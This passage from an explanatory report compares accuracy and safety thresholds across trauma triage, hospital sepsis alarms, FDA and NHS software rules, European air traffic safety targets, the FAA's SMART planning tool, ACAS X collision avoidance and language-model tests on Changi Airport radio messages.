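The same problem affects under-triage. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* found 98% under-triage at one Stockholm hospital without a trauma centre, and explains that the College divides by a different total, everyone who didn't prompt the highest level of response. If going to a trauma centre is used as a proxy for that response, the same decisions give Ontario a rate of about 10% instead of 63.5%, which is still twice the limit.

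A hospital or ambulance service that writes such limits into a contract for an AI triage system would need to define them exactly. If the system assesses 1,000 injured patients, 132 of them severely injured, as in Ontario, and misses 5% of the severe cases, it misses about seven people. A 35% limit on over-triage would then allow it to send about 300 patients with minor injuries to a trauma centre if the limit is a share of all patients with minor injuries, but fewer than 70 if it is a share of the patients who arrive at the centre.

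The *Taipei* study states that no trauma system covering all hospitals in its area meets the recommended limits on under-triage while keeping over-triage acceptable. The College's 5% limit therefore reflects how serious under-triage is, not what good paramedics currently achieve. Improvements can also fade. In Ontario, new triage guidelines in 2015 immediately reduced under-triage by 15.2%, but it then rose by 2.4% a year. If those changes compound, under-triage was only about 5% below its starting level after five years.

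### An alarm that is right 14% of the time

Hospitals also use alarms to find patients who are about to become much sicker. A common target is sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ damage and can kill quickly. Suppose an alarm monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will develop sepsis, a base rate of 2%. It catches 80% of the cases (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the other patients (its specificity). It catches 16 of the 20 cases and gives 98 false alarms, so only 14% of its 114 alarms are correct.

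Whether that is good enough depends on what staff do when the alarm sounds. If a nurse spends ten minutes checking each patient, the checks take 19 hours, or about 71 minutes for each case caught. This is worthwhile if finding a case early is worth more than about six needless checks, which seems likely for sepsis. If every alarm led straight to antibiotics instead, 98 patients would get a drug they didn't need, and the hospital would want a much higher positive predictive value.

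The alarm is also less valuable if staff already know about the cases it detects. If doctors had recognised ten of the 16 cases before it sounded, it would add only six, with more than three hours of nursing time needed for each. Counting all 16 as successes would overstate the benefit.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, which makes electronic record systems for hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. One weakness was that its inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an outside test on admitted patients that Wong, Otles and colleagues published in 2021. At standard settings, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases,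 and 12% of its alarms were right.

In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the revised version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They set the alarm threshold at each system to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

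| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Alarm threshold (0–100) | Flagged visits with sepsis | Alarms per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The revised model was better than the original at every site. At the same sensitivity, between 7% and 14% of the visits flagged by the original involved sepsis. But a hospital can't assume it will get another hospital's results. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would catch fewer than 60% of cases. Differences in sepsis rates don't explain all of the variation, since MetroHealth had the lowest rate but a higher share of correct alarms than Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding infections that patients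 already have when they arrive than more complex cases that begin in hospital.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model isn't reliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the alarm catches 60% of the rest, it catches about 42% of the total. Staff may recognise many of the excluded patients on sight, but without help from the alarm.

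When the alarm was right, it typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. That could be enough time to change treatment. But the study counted only patients who eventually received antibiotics and tests for infection, so it can't show how the model handles cases that everyone missed. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alarms reduced deaths, and call for research on that question. They also note reports of better accuracy for COMPOSER and two other sepsis systems. A hospital choosing between these systems would still need to know what happened to patients after staff received the alarms.

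### Alert fatigue

The last column of the table is higher than the share of correct visits would suggest because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. A patient who stays three days gets 288 scores, and one whose score stays high can set off many alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated the revised Epic model by hospital stay and by prediction. When it counted each stay once, 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. When it counted each prediction, about 4% of alarms were right, or roughly 24 false alarms for every true one.

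The study describes that rate as likely to be unsustainable because it could cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alarms. The calculation doesn't measure how staff would respond, so this is a judgement. Even a moderate loss of attention could undo the advantage of a sensitive alarm. In the example with 1,000 patients, if staff responded to only 60% of alarms, they would act on about ten of the 20 cases. A stricter alarm with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity would catch 14 cases and give 49 false alarms. If staff trusted it more and responded to 90% of its alarms, they would act on about 13 cases.

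Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms by silencing repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocks further alarms for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alarms were still false. It could also hide a real change. If a patient had a false alarm at 08:00 and became ill at noon, the next alarm could not sound until 16:00. Wong and colleagues recommend adding a bedside nurse's check or a team meeting, which could separate real cases from false alarms before a doctor has to respond.

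### Time-critical software and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. To qualify for it, software must inform a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

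The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions might not allow this kind of review. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this point from one criterion to another in January 2026 but continues to regulate such software. The agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". According to Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), software that detects sepsis or stroke from real-time data remains a regulated device, whereas a drug interaction check or a long-term risk calculator can fall outside the definition of a device.

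The FDA's approach depends on how much harm an error could do and whether someone has time to catch it. A calculator that influences a decision about heart disease could contribute to a death, but the doctor may have days to question its advice. This is a sensible reason for lighter regulation if doctors do question the advice. However, explanations for such advice vary in quality, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence that it is wrong.

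### Hospital software outside device review

The FDA guidance doesn't apply to scheduling or other administrative software that has no part in clinical decisions, according to Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026). It usually wouldn't cover a program that fits operations into the available theatre hours or forecasts total bed demand. It could cover a program that ranks patients by clinical urgency, because it treats a cue about priority as decision support if the developer intends the cue to influence a clinician.

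An administrative error can still harm patients. King and colleagues cite research linking a shortage of suitable beds to longer stays and a greater risk of medical errors. When the FDA doesn't review software, the hospital has to check it, and may not do so carefully. Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly introduce even sepsis models without testing them on their own patients.

England has safety standards for a range of hospital software, from patient records to clinical decision support. DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt their products. Both groups must assess the risks to patients, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Developers must also keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and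 DCB0160* explains. A hospital that adopts a scheduling program may therefore have to consider how a wrong schedule could hurt someone, even if the program isn't a medical device.

Compliance is mandatory, but NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* lets developers and hospitals decide how to meet the requirements. Two hospitals could both follow the DCB0160 standard and accept different miss rates from the same alarm. Some difference is reasonable, since a hospital with more nurses can check more false alarms and can therefore choose a more sensitive setting.

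NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026. HTN, a health technology news service, reported that one reason is the shift towards software that developers update frequently. Part of the London bed forecast, for example, changes every night, so a safety officer who assessed it in January would need a way to check whether it was still as accurate in the worst week of the next flu season.

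## How does air traffic control decide what is accurate enough?

Unlike English hospitals, European air traffic services have had a common number to work from since 2001. It comes from *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (ESARR 4), published that year by EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. Air traffic management (ATM) covers the work of controllers, the planning of traffic flows and the design of airspace.

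ESARR 4 sets a target level of safety, the highest accident rate that an aviation authority accepts. Air traffic management may contribute directly to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ commercial aircraft accidents per flight hour, or one in about 65 million hours. An airspace with 10 million flight hours a year would reach that limit with one such accident every six and a half years.

European planners wanted to keep the number of accidents from rising as traffic grew, so the accident rate per hour had to fall. According to EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005), experts judged how much air traffic management could acceptably contribute to accidents and compared their judgment with 20 years of accident records. They didn't rely on the records alone because the data were inconsistent and could make air traffic management look safer than it was, leading to an unrealistically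 strict limit.

The target counts accidents rather than deaths because, according to EUROCONTROL, the number of deaths depends on things air traffic management doesn't control, such as the size of the aircraft. A collision between two full airliners therefore counts the same as one between two nearly empty ones. HSE, by contrast, proposes a separate limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people.

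### Severity classes

ESARR 4 sorts the possible effects of a failure into five classes. The class depends on how close the aircraft come to each other or to the ground, and on whether the pilots or controllers can still recover.

| Class | Example | Highest rate in ESARR 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accident | Two aircraft collide | 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour |
| 2. Serious incident | Aircraft come within half the minimum distance, and nobody fully controls the situation | None |
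| 3. Major incident | Aircraft come within half the minimum distance, but pilots or controllers can recover | None |
| 4. Significant incident | A controller's workload rises | None |
| 5. No immediate effect on safety | A failure creates no hazardous condition | None |

A hazard's worst credible effect determines its severity class, and assessors can't assume that luck will prevent a collision. EUROCONTROL set a numerical limit only for accidents because it had no reliable Europe-wide data on incidents. It left the other limits to national regulators.

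### Sharing the target among hazards

The limit applies to air traffic management as a whole, so somebody has to divide it among the individual systems before it can guide the design of any one of them. EUROCONTROL warns that otherwise the builders of each system could use up the entire limit. But ESARR 4 doesn't prescribe a method for dividing it.

*Examples of Safety Objective Classification Scheme* works through the division for a new air traffic control centre. The centre's airspace had about 102,400 flight hours in 2000. The analysts added 10% for uncertainty and assumed growth of 6.7% a year until 2015:

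102,400 × 1.1 × 1.067¹⁵ ≈ 298,000 flight hours a year

Multiplying this by 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ gives 0.00462 accidents a year, or one every 217 years. A year has 8,766 hours, so the limit is 5.27 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per operating hour of the centre. The analysts had found eight hazards that could lead to an accident and allowed for ten, so each hazard gets a tenth of that limit, 5.27 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

For less severe effects they used higher limits, again assuming ten hazards in each class.

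| Worst effect | Limit for each hazard, per hour | One hazard may occur every | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 5.27 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,165 years | 217 years |
| Serious incident | 5.27 × 10⁻⁷ | 217 years | 22 years |
| Major incident | 5.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 years | 2 years |
| Significant incident | 5.27 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 days | 8 days |

The analysts assumed that every hazard leads to its worst effect, which makes the limits stricter than they might need to be. But they also used the traffic assumed for 2015, which makes each hourly limit about 2.6 times looser than the traffic of 2000 would, even though they described this choice as conservative. The limits are looser because more traffic means more permitted accidents a year.

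The same document derives a limit for one function, a datalink through which controllers and pilots exchange text messages. The analysts accepted 10⁻⁴ major incidents per flight hour and divided this among 100 hazards, which gives 10⁻⁶ each. Experts estimated that other safeguards would prevent the incident in nine cases out of ten, so each hazard is allowed to occur ten times as often, at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. With ten relevant messages per flight hour, the datalink may produce a given hazard, such as a clearance that reaches the wrong aircraft, in at most one message in a million.

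The one-in-a-million limit is less strict than it sounds. A control unit with a million flight hours a year could have each of the 100 hazards ten times a year and still comply. A tenth of those 1,000 events would become major incidents, or about two a week.

Much of this depends on judgement. The limit for serious incidents is ten times the limit for accidents at the control centre, and 100 times in the datalink scheme. Brüggen's *Safety Risk Assessment Process for multi-ANSP changes* describes a third scheme, from a group of central European air traffic services, in which it is 1,000 times. That scheme also assumes 100 hazards for each control unit. Comparing the limit for one hazard in two of these schemes would show little about which system was safer.

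Mistakes are also hard to see when the numbers are small. An example in Brüggen's slides gives the rate for ten events in 500,000 flight hours as 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the correct figure is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Each of the scheme's risk bands spans a factor of ten, so this mistake would put the events one band too low.

### From a failure rate to a software requirement

The datalink's programmers now have a target failure rate, but they can't prove in advance that their code meets it. Engineers can estimate how quickly equipment such as a power supply wears out, whereas software gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions arise. Its failure rate therefore depends on undiscovered mistakes and how often users trigger them.

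EUROCONTROL considers it infeasible to show numerically, before a system enters service, that good training or good programming practice will achieve a particular failure rate. That claim has to rest on professional judgement, which experience may later confirm. In practice, a stricter limit on the failure rate means stricter rules for developing the software. Aircraft certification similarly uses "assurance levels" to link the severity of a failure to the amount of review, testing and documentation the developer must complete.

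The numerical limit is still useful because developers can use it to decide how much rigour a function needs. The air traffic service can also check the assumptions behind it by counting wrong messages every month and comparing them with the assumed rate. Checking an accident limit directly is impractical because it would take 65 million flight hours. If an assumption fails, for example because traffic doubles, the service has to reassess the safety argument that relied on it.

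### What counts as a direct contribution

Under ESARR 4, air traffic management contributes directly to an accident if at least one air traffic management event was directly in the chain of causes and the accident would not have happened without it. This definition works well when a controller clears two aircraft onto the same runway. It is harder to apply when a pilot descends too low and the controller could have noticed but didn't, because the pilot's error started the sequence but a timely warning would have ended it.

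EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft on navigation projects, calls the definition "surprisingly difficult" to apply. Different groups draw the boundaries of air traffic management in different places, and those boundaries may move. For instance, a new approach procedure changes what the controller and the flight crew do.

The draft therefore proposes starting from accidents of all causes. Its dataset has 129 fatal accidents of large Western-built commercial jets between 1990 and 2002. Of these, 65 were of types that air traffic management can significantly influence: 34 controlled flights into terrain, 20 landing accidents, seven runway collisions, three mid-air collisions and one encounter with another aircraft's wake turbulence. Only ten of the 65 were collisions with other aircraft, the kind that controllers exist to prevent. The calculated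 accident rate could therefore change considerably depending on how many of the other 55 are counted as direct contributions.

The draft estimates the share due to air traffic management and derives a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for 2015, which is 60% higher than ESARR 4's but of the same order of magnitude. Brüggen's scheme, when converted to accidents per flight with a direct contribution, is about four times as lenient as ESARR 4. He attributes a factor of two to ESARR 4's traffic forecasts, which were too high. The targets agree closely enough to guide design, but a service that missed its target by a factor of two couldn't be sure whether the cause was poor safety or the way the target was defined.

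### The target's legal status

ESARR 4's figure of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ is no longer a general legal limit in the European Union. Since January 2020, Regulation 2017/373 has governed how air traffic services assess changes to their systems. It requires specific and verifiable safety criteria, which can be a numerical level of risk or another measure related to risk. Services can still use the ESARR 4 figure as a reference, and older safety assessments contain limits derived from it.

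Brüggen describes both alternatives to an absolute limit. In a relative assessment, analysts estimate the present risk and judge whether the change makes each step towards a collision more or less likely. In a proxy assessment, they measure something closely linked to risk. His example is a control tower that replaces paper flight strips with a screen. Controllers might then spend more time looking down and less looking out of the window, so the criterion is that head-down time must not increase. The service checks this in simulations before and after the change.

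These methods are often more practical for AI tools, because a service can measure head-down time in a week but can't measure a collision rate. However, if a unit already has too much risk, a relative assessment that only requires "no worse than before" will leave that risk in place.

### SMART and planning hours ahead

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began limited use of an AI planning system around Washington, DC, as the first step in a national rollout. The system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), comes from Air Space Intelligence, whose software suggests routes to Alaska Airlines' dispatchers. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA staff can then consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days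 in advance.

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. Staff must review its recommendations. SMART doesn't control aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for keeping them apart.

Most errors in such a plan cause delays. Suppose SMART predicts that thunderstorms will overload a sector, the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles. Holding flights on the ground would cause 120 minutes of delay in total. If the FAA does nothing and the overload happens, diversions and holding in the air will lead to 600 minutes of delay. Judged on delay alone, holding flights on the ground is worthwhile if the chance of an overload is at least 20% (120 / 600), so the FAA could sensibly act on predictions that are wrong four times out of five.

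An overload also makes the controllers' work harder, which ESARR 4 would class as at least a significant incident. The European control centre in the earlier example could accept a given hazard of that class once every 79 days. American services don't have to use those classes, but the comparison shows why a planning tool can still need safety requirements. Controllers can usually relieve an overload by slowing or rerouting traffic if they see it coming. If managers reduce staffing or accept more flights because a tool wrongly predicts a quiet afternoon, controllers could lose some of that warning.

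The time available to review a plan also varies within the same programme. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the contract covers a second system, Flow Management Data and Services, which SMART enhances. This system also models traffic in real time to plan local reroutes around severe weather. A reviewer who has two days to question a schedule change may have only minutes to question a reroute, so a single accuracy requirement would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

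The FAA's fact sheet gives "zero delays at the start of the day" as the goal but contains no accuracy figures or safety assessment. The FAA may have done a safety assessment, but outsiders can't tell from the fact sheet how often SMART is wrong.

Congressman Don Beyer, whose Virginia district is near the Washington airports, called for the AI-supported air traffic tool to be suspended on the day it launched. He said that controllers had not been consulted or trained (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). By 2 October, a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). But a week later, he and five other members of Congress led a letter asking the FAA to pause the system.

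In their letter (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the signatories wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. Several sources had told them that frontline safety staff heard about the launch only days ahead or not at all. The signatories also objected to the choice of Washington, where a passenger jet and a military helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. On 24 November, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that House Democrats were still asking for details of testing, training and oversight.

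Controllers' representatives were more favourable before the launch. In April, Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said that "humans will separate airplanes" and that the country lacked a system to help manage its airspace before the day begins, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. The later complaints do not contradict this, because a controller can want a planning tool and still object to learning about it a few days before it arrives. Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, also supports the programme.

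Other critics think the tool won't solve bigger problems with air traffic control, Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. In an earlier article, Rose reported doubts about whether software that helps airline dispatchers can scale up to the whole US airspace. A shared national forecast could also lead every FAA facility to make the same mistake, such as sending traffic to the same gap in the weather.

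The limited launch is a reasonable way to find such faults if the FAA records them. The agency could compare predicted with actual traffic in each sector and publish how many overloads SMART missed and how many it falsely predicted. Critics could answer more of their questions with those two figures than with the number of data streams.

### Conflict alerts and the last few minutes

If planning fails and two aircraft head towards each other, a controller usually notices and turns one of them. As a second check, software on the ground projects each aircraft's path forward, typically by up to about two minutes, and sounds an alert if the aircraft would come too close. Two airliners that approach head-on at 480 knots each are 32 nautical miles apart two minutes before they meet. The controller can still solve the problem with one instruction but has little time to find out whether the alert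 is right.

Many alerts are false because the software has no information about what the pilots intend. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 31,000 feet and another is climbing below it at 2,000 feet a minute, with permission to climb only to 30,000. As the second aircraft passes 28,000 feet, a simple projection shows it reaching the first one's altitude in 90 seconds, and the alert sounds. The pilot then levels off as planned. If the software projected only 30 seconds ahead, the aircraft would level off before any alert, but the controller would have just 30 seconds to act if the pilot forgot.

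Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 alerts at American en route centres and found that 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% at individual centres. The average positive predictive value was therefore 55%, much higher than the 14% for the sepsis alarm in the 1,000-patient example.

Wickens and colleagues examined whether false alerts made controllers ignore real ones. Controllers at centres with more false alerts responded to fewer alerts overall, but there was no evidence that they ignored real ones or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. This suggests that they treated alerts as a backup to their own monitoring and could quickly tell from the radar display whether one mattered.

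The result may not apply in other settings, because a nurse can't see sepsis on a screen the way a controller sees two converging tracks, and a resident can't easily check a tornado warning. It might not apply to future controllers either, if software takes over enough routine monitoring that they no longer notice most conflicts first.

Brüggen includes the false-alert rate as one possible proxy for risk. But a service judged on that rate alone would score better by turning the alerts off. A useful criterion would also limit missed conflicts, or the share of real conflicts for which the alert came too late.

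Regulators also have to decide whether designers can count on these alerts when setting limits for other systems. If an assessor assumes that controllers, conflict alerts and the onboard collision avoidance system each catch 90% of the remaining errors, only one error in 1,000 gets through, and the first system's limit can be 1,000 times looser. That assumption fails if one fault, such as a wrong altitude report from an aircraft, misleads all three. EUROCONTROL's guidance says a national regulator may have a policy on whether such safety nets count and suggests settling this at the start of a project.

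### ACAS X and the last few seconds

The last automatic protection against a collision is on board the aircraft. The established system, TCAS II, and its successor, ACAS X, detect nearby aircraft through their transponders and instruct pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either. The instruction typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and pilots should begin to respond within about five seconds.

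Pilots should follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller has told them something different. In July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet approached each other over Überlingen, Germany. The passenger crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS instructed them to climb. The cargo crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died. When crews have so little time, checking an instruction against a second source can be more dangerous than following it unchecked, so designers have to find the system's errors before it is used in flight.

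*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how engineers built the logic of ACAS X. The rules in the older system, TCAS II, were written by hand. For ACAS X, the engineers instead specified how aircraft tend to move and set a penalty for each outcome, based on how bad it would be. The penalty is very high for a near-collision and low for an alert, with an extra penalty for a reversal from "climb" to "descend" because it confuses pilots. A computer then calculated the best instruction for each situation in advance.

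A situation, *s*, includes the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they are closest and any instruction already in force. The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. For each instruction *a*, the expected cost is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost + average cost of the situations that could follow

where the average assumes that the system will choose the best instruction at every later step. The results go into a large table. In flight, ACAS X doesn't know the exact situation, so it represents its estimate as several possible situations, each with a weight. It looks up the cost of every instruction in each of them, averages the costs and issues the cheapest instruction.

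In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. There is a 10% chance that the other aircraft is at an unsafe altitude, in which case the chance of a collision is 20% if the system stays silent and 2% if the pilot climbs. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for silence and 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.012 for an instruction to climb. The system therefore tells the pilot to climb, even though silence would lead to a collision in only one such case in 50. If the designers doubled the penalty for an alert, the total for climbing would be 0.022 and the system would stay silent. ACAS X thus extends the decision threshold to a sequence of choices, but people still have to set the penalties.

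The developers chose the penalties by trial and error. They simulated very large numbers of encounters, generated from statistical models of recorded air traffic, and counted near-collisions and alerts. If the logic gave too many unnecessary alerts, they adjusted the penalties and recalculated the table. One round of this tuning took fifteen months. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the new logic could reduce both near-collisions and alerts compared with TCAS, which changing the threshold of a fixed alarm could not do.

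Simulations only cover the encounters that their models generate, so they might miss dangerous situations. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) used mathematical proof to check for these. It worked out the positions and speeds from which each instruction is guaranteed to prevent a near-collision, assuming that the pilot responds within a set time and with a set acceleration. It then compared these safe regions with the instructions in a version of ACAS X still in development.

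In some situations, the two disagreed. Not every disagreement was a fault, since the system might issue a stronger instruction a second later, and sometimes no instruction can guarantee safety. But the comparison gave the developers specific cases to examine before the system entered service. The proof's guarantee no longer holds if a pilot responds more slowly than the proof assumes.

A version of the system for drones uses a table that takes up a lot of memory, so researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that approximate it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a way to check whether such networks satisfy a property for every input in a given range. They proved some safety properties and found inputs that violated others. A network that approximates a carefully tested table can therefore introduce new errors, although methods exist to find some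 of them while the networks are small.

International committees had to agree on a standard before airlines could use ACAS X. In October 2014 the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA expected this in 2018. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, argues that the FAA settled the questions critics now raise about SMART when it approved an AI-based collision avoidance system years ago. The FAA does have a way of approving such systems, but its approval of ACAS X relied on years of simulation and on a fixed table that others could examine. That approval shows what good evidence for SMART might look like, but it isn't evidence for SMART itself.

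### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems into levels by how they divide work with people. EASA (2026) describes the levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct link to a decision | Sorting last month's radar recordings by type of traffic |
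| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting a route around a storm |
| 2 | Acts automatically in cooperation with a person, who oversees it | Sending routine messages to aircraft while a controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Keeping delivery drones apart |

A system's EASA level doesn't determine how dangerous its errors would be. A program that suggests tomorrow's departure times and one that suggests a turn 30 seconds before a possible collision could both be at level 1. EASA therefore requires more evidence when the safety risk is higher and when people rely more on the system.

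In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). They address the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA says they should maintain the current level of safety. In June 2026, it proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which develops its guidance and will support future rules. The second issue, from 2024, already covered systems at levels 1 and 2.

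According to EASA, AI makes the last step from a safety target to software harder. With conventional software, engineers can break a requirement for the whole system into requirements for each part, then check the code against them. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its training data, so it may be impossible to capture fully in such requirements. EASA therefore also expects evidence that the data are accurate and representative, that the system copes with unusual conditions, and that its operator will notice if performance declines. For a system like SMART, this could mean showing that the training data include enough days with severe storms, when a wrong plan would do the most harm.

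### When a tool needs no qualification

Under an EASA exception, an AI tool that an approved organisation uses may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if people or other systems fully and independently verify its outputs. If the organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

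A program that proposes new arrangements of air routes could be wrong half the time without endangering anyone, as long as a separate program and a team of experts check every proposal against all the safety rules. The organisation would then need strong evidence that the check works, but it could sensibly save effort by gathering much less evidence about the program that makes the proposals.

It is hard to make a check both full and independent. Reviewers who examine only one recommendation in ten, or who confirm that a route avoids storms without checking whether it overloads a sector, have not done a full check. Their check also isn't independent if they look at the same forecast on the same screen as the tool used. EASA warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

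The FAA's assurance that staff review every SMART recommendation would therefore not satisfy EASA's principle, which doesn't bind the FAA. The reviewers would also need other sources of information and enough time. If SMART made 500 recommendations a day and each took ten minutes to check fully, the checks would take 83 hours a day, which is more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts. A service without enough staff would have to qualify the tool or use fewer of its recommendations.

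## How reliable are AI systems at these planning tasks today?

A service that can check only some of its AI system's recommendations needs to know how many are likely to be wrong. Researchers have measured accuracy on several tasks close to air traffic control and emergency planning, and the best results range from 42% of answers entirely correct to about 97%. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in how researchers score them, so a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing both.

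The age of the models also matters, because most of the experiments used models from 2024 to mid-2026. These are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest public models of late 2026.

### Understanding radio messages at Changi Airport

In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand what controllers and pilots say while aircraft move on the ground. They gave 11 models transcripts of 1,000 radio messages recorded at Singapore's Changi Airport in March 2025. For each message, a model had to identify the type of action, such as holding, taxiing or giving way, and details such as the callsign and the runway.

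Five licensed tower controllers in Beijing rated how much it would matter if somebody missed or misunderstood each kind of detail. From their ratings, a callsign got a weight of 1.00, a runway 0.95, a radio frequency 0.30 and a greeting 0.05. The score for a message is then

score = *r* × (weight of the correct critical details / weight of all critical details)

where *r* is 1 if the model identifies the right type of action. If it doesn't, *r* is 0 for a high-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one.

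Suppose a controller tells an aircraft to give way to a tow truck. The critical details are the callsign (weight 1.00) and the vehicle (weight 0.65). A model that gets the callsign right and the vehicle wrong scores 1.00 / 1.65, or about 0.61. If it makes the high-risk mistake of treating the instruction as permission to taxi, it scores zero. Chang and colleagues also calculated a strict score, which gives credit only if the action and every critical detail are correct, so both of these answers would score zero on it.

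The table compares these scores with F1, a common measure that combines the share of real details a model finds with the share of the details it reports that are correct. A perfect score is 1 in every column.

| Model | Details (F1) | Weighted by consequence | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
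| DeepSeek Chat | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Gemini 3 Pro does best in the first column, but GPT-5.1 gets the whole message right about 60% more often. The best models identified callsigns more than 94% of the time, while some others found fewer than 20% of the runways. Runways make up only 1.4% of the labelled details, so missing most of them would barely change a simple count of correct details.

Some of the failures under the strict score may be differences in labelling or wording, and about a quarter of the messages were low-risk exchanges such as greetings, so the score doesn't measure the rate of dangerous misunderstandings. The models also had no examples to learn from and saw each message without the conversation before it, which would lead a human controller to make mistakes too.

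GPT-4o-mini did much worse when speech recognition software transcribed the recordings first. Its weighted score fell from 0.45 to at most 0.07, and its strict score fell from 0.16 to zero. Chang and colleagues ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini, which is small and much older than current models, and with general-purpose speech recognition. The result shows that a misheard callsign or runway can easily ruin an answer, but a stronger model might recover more of the meaning from context.

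Speed would also limit some of these models. Gemini 3 Pro took an average of 14.6 seconds per message, long enough for an aircraft taxiing at 15 knots to travel more than 110 metres. GPT-5.1 took four seconds. Both models date from late 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how far their successors have narrowed the gap between partly and entirely correct answers.

### Nine models in the controller's seat

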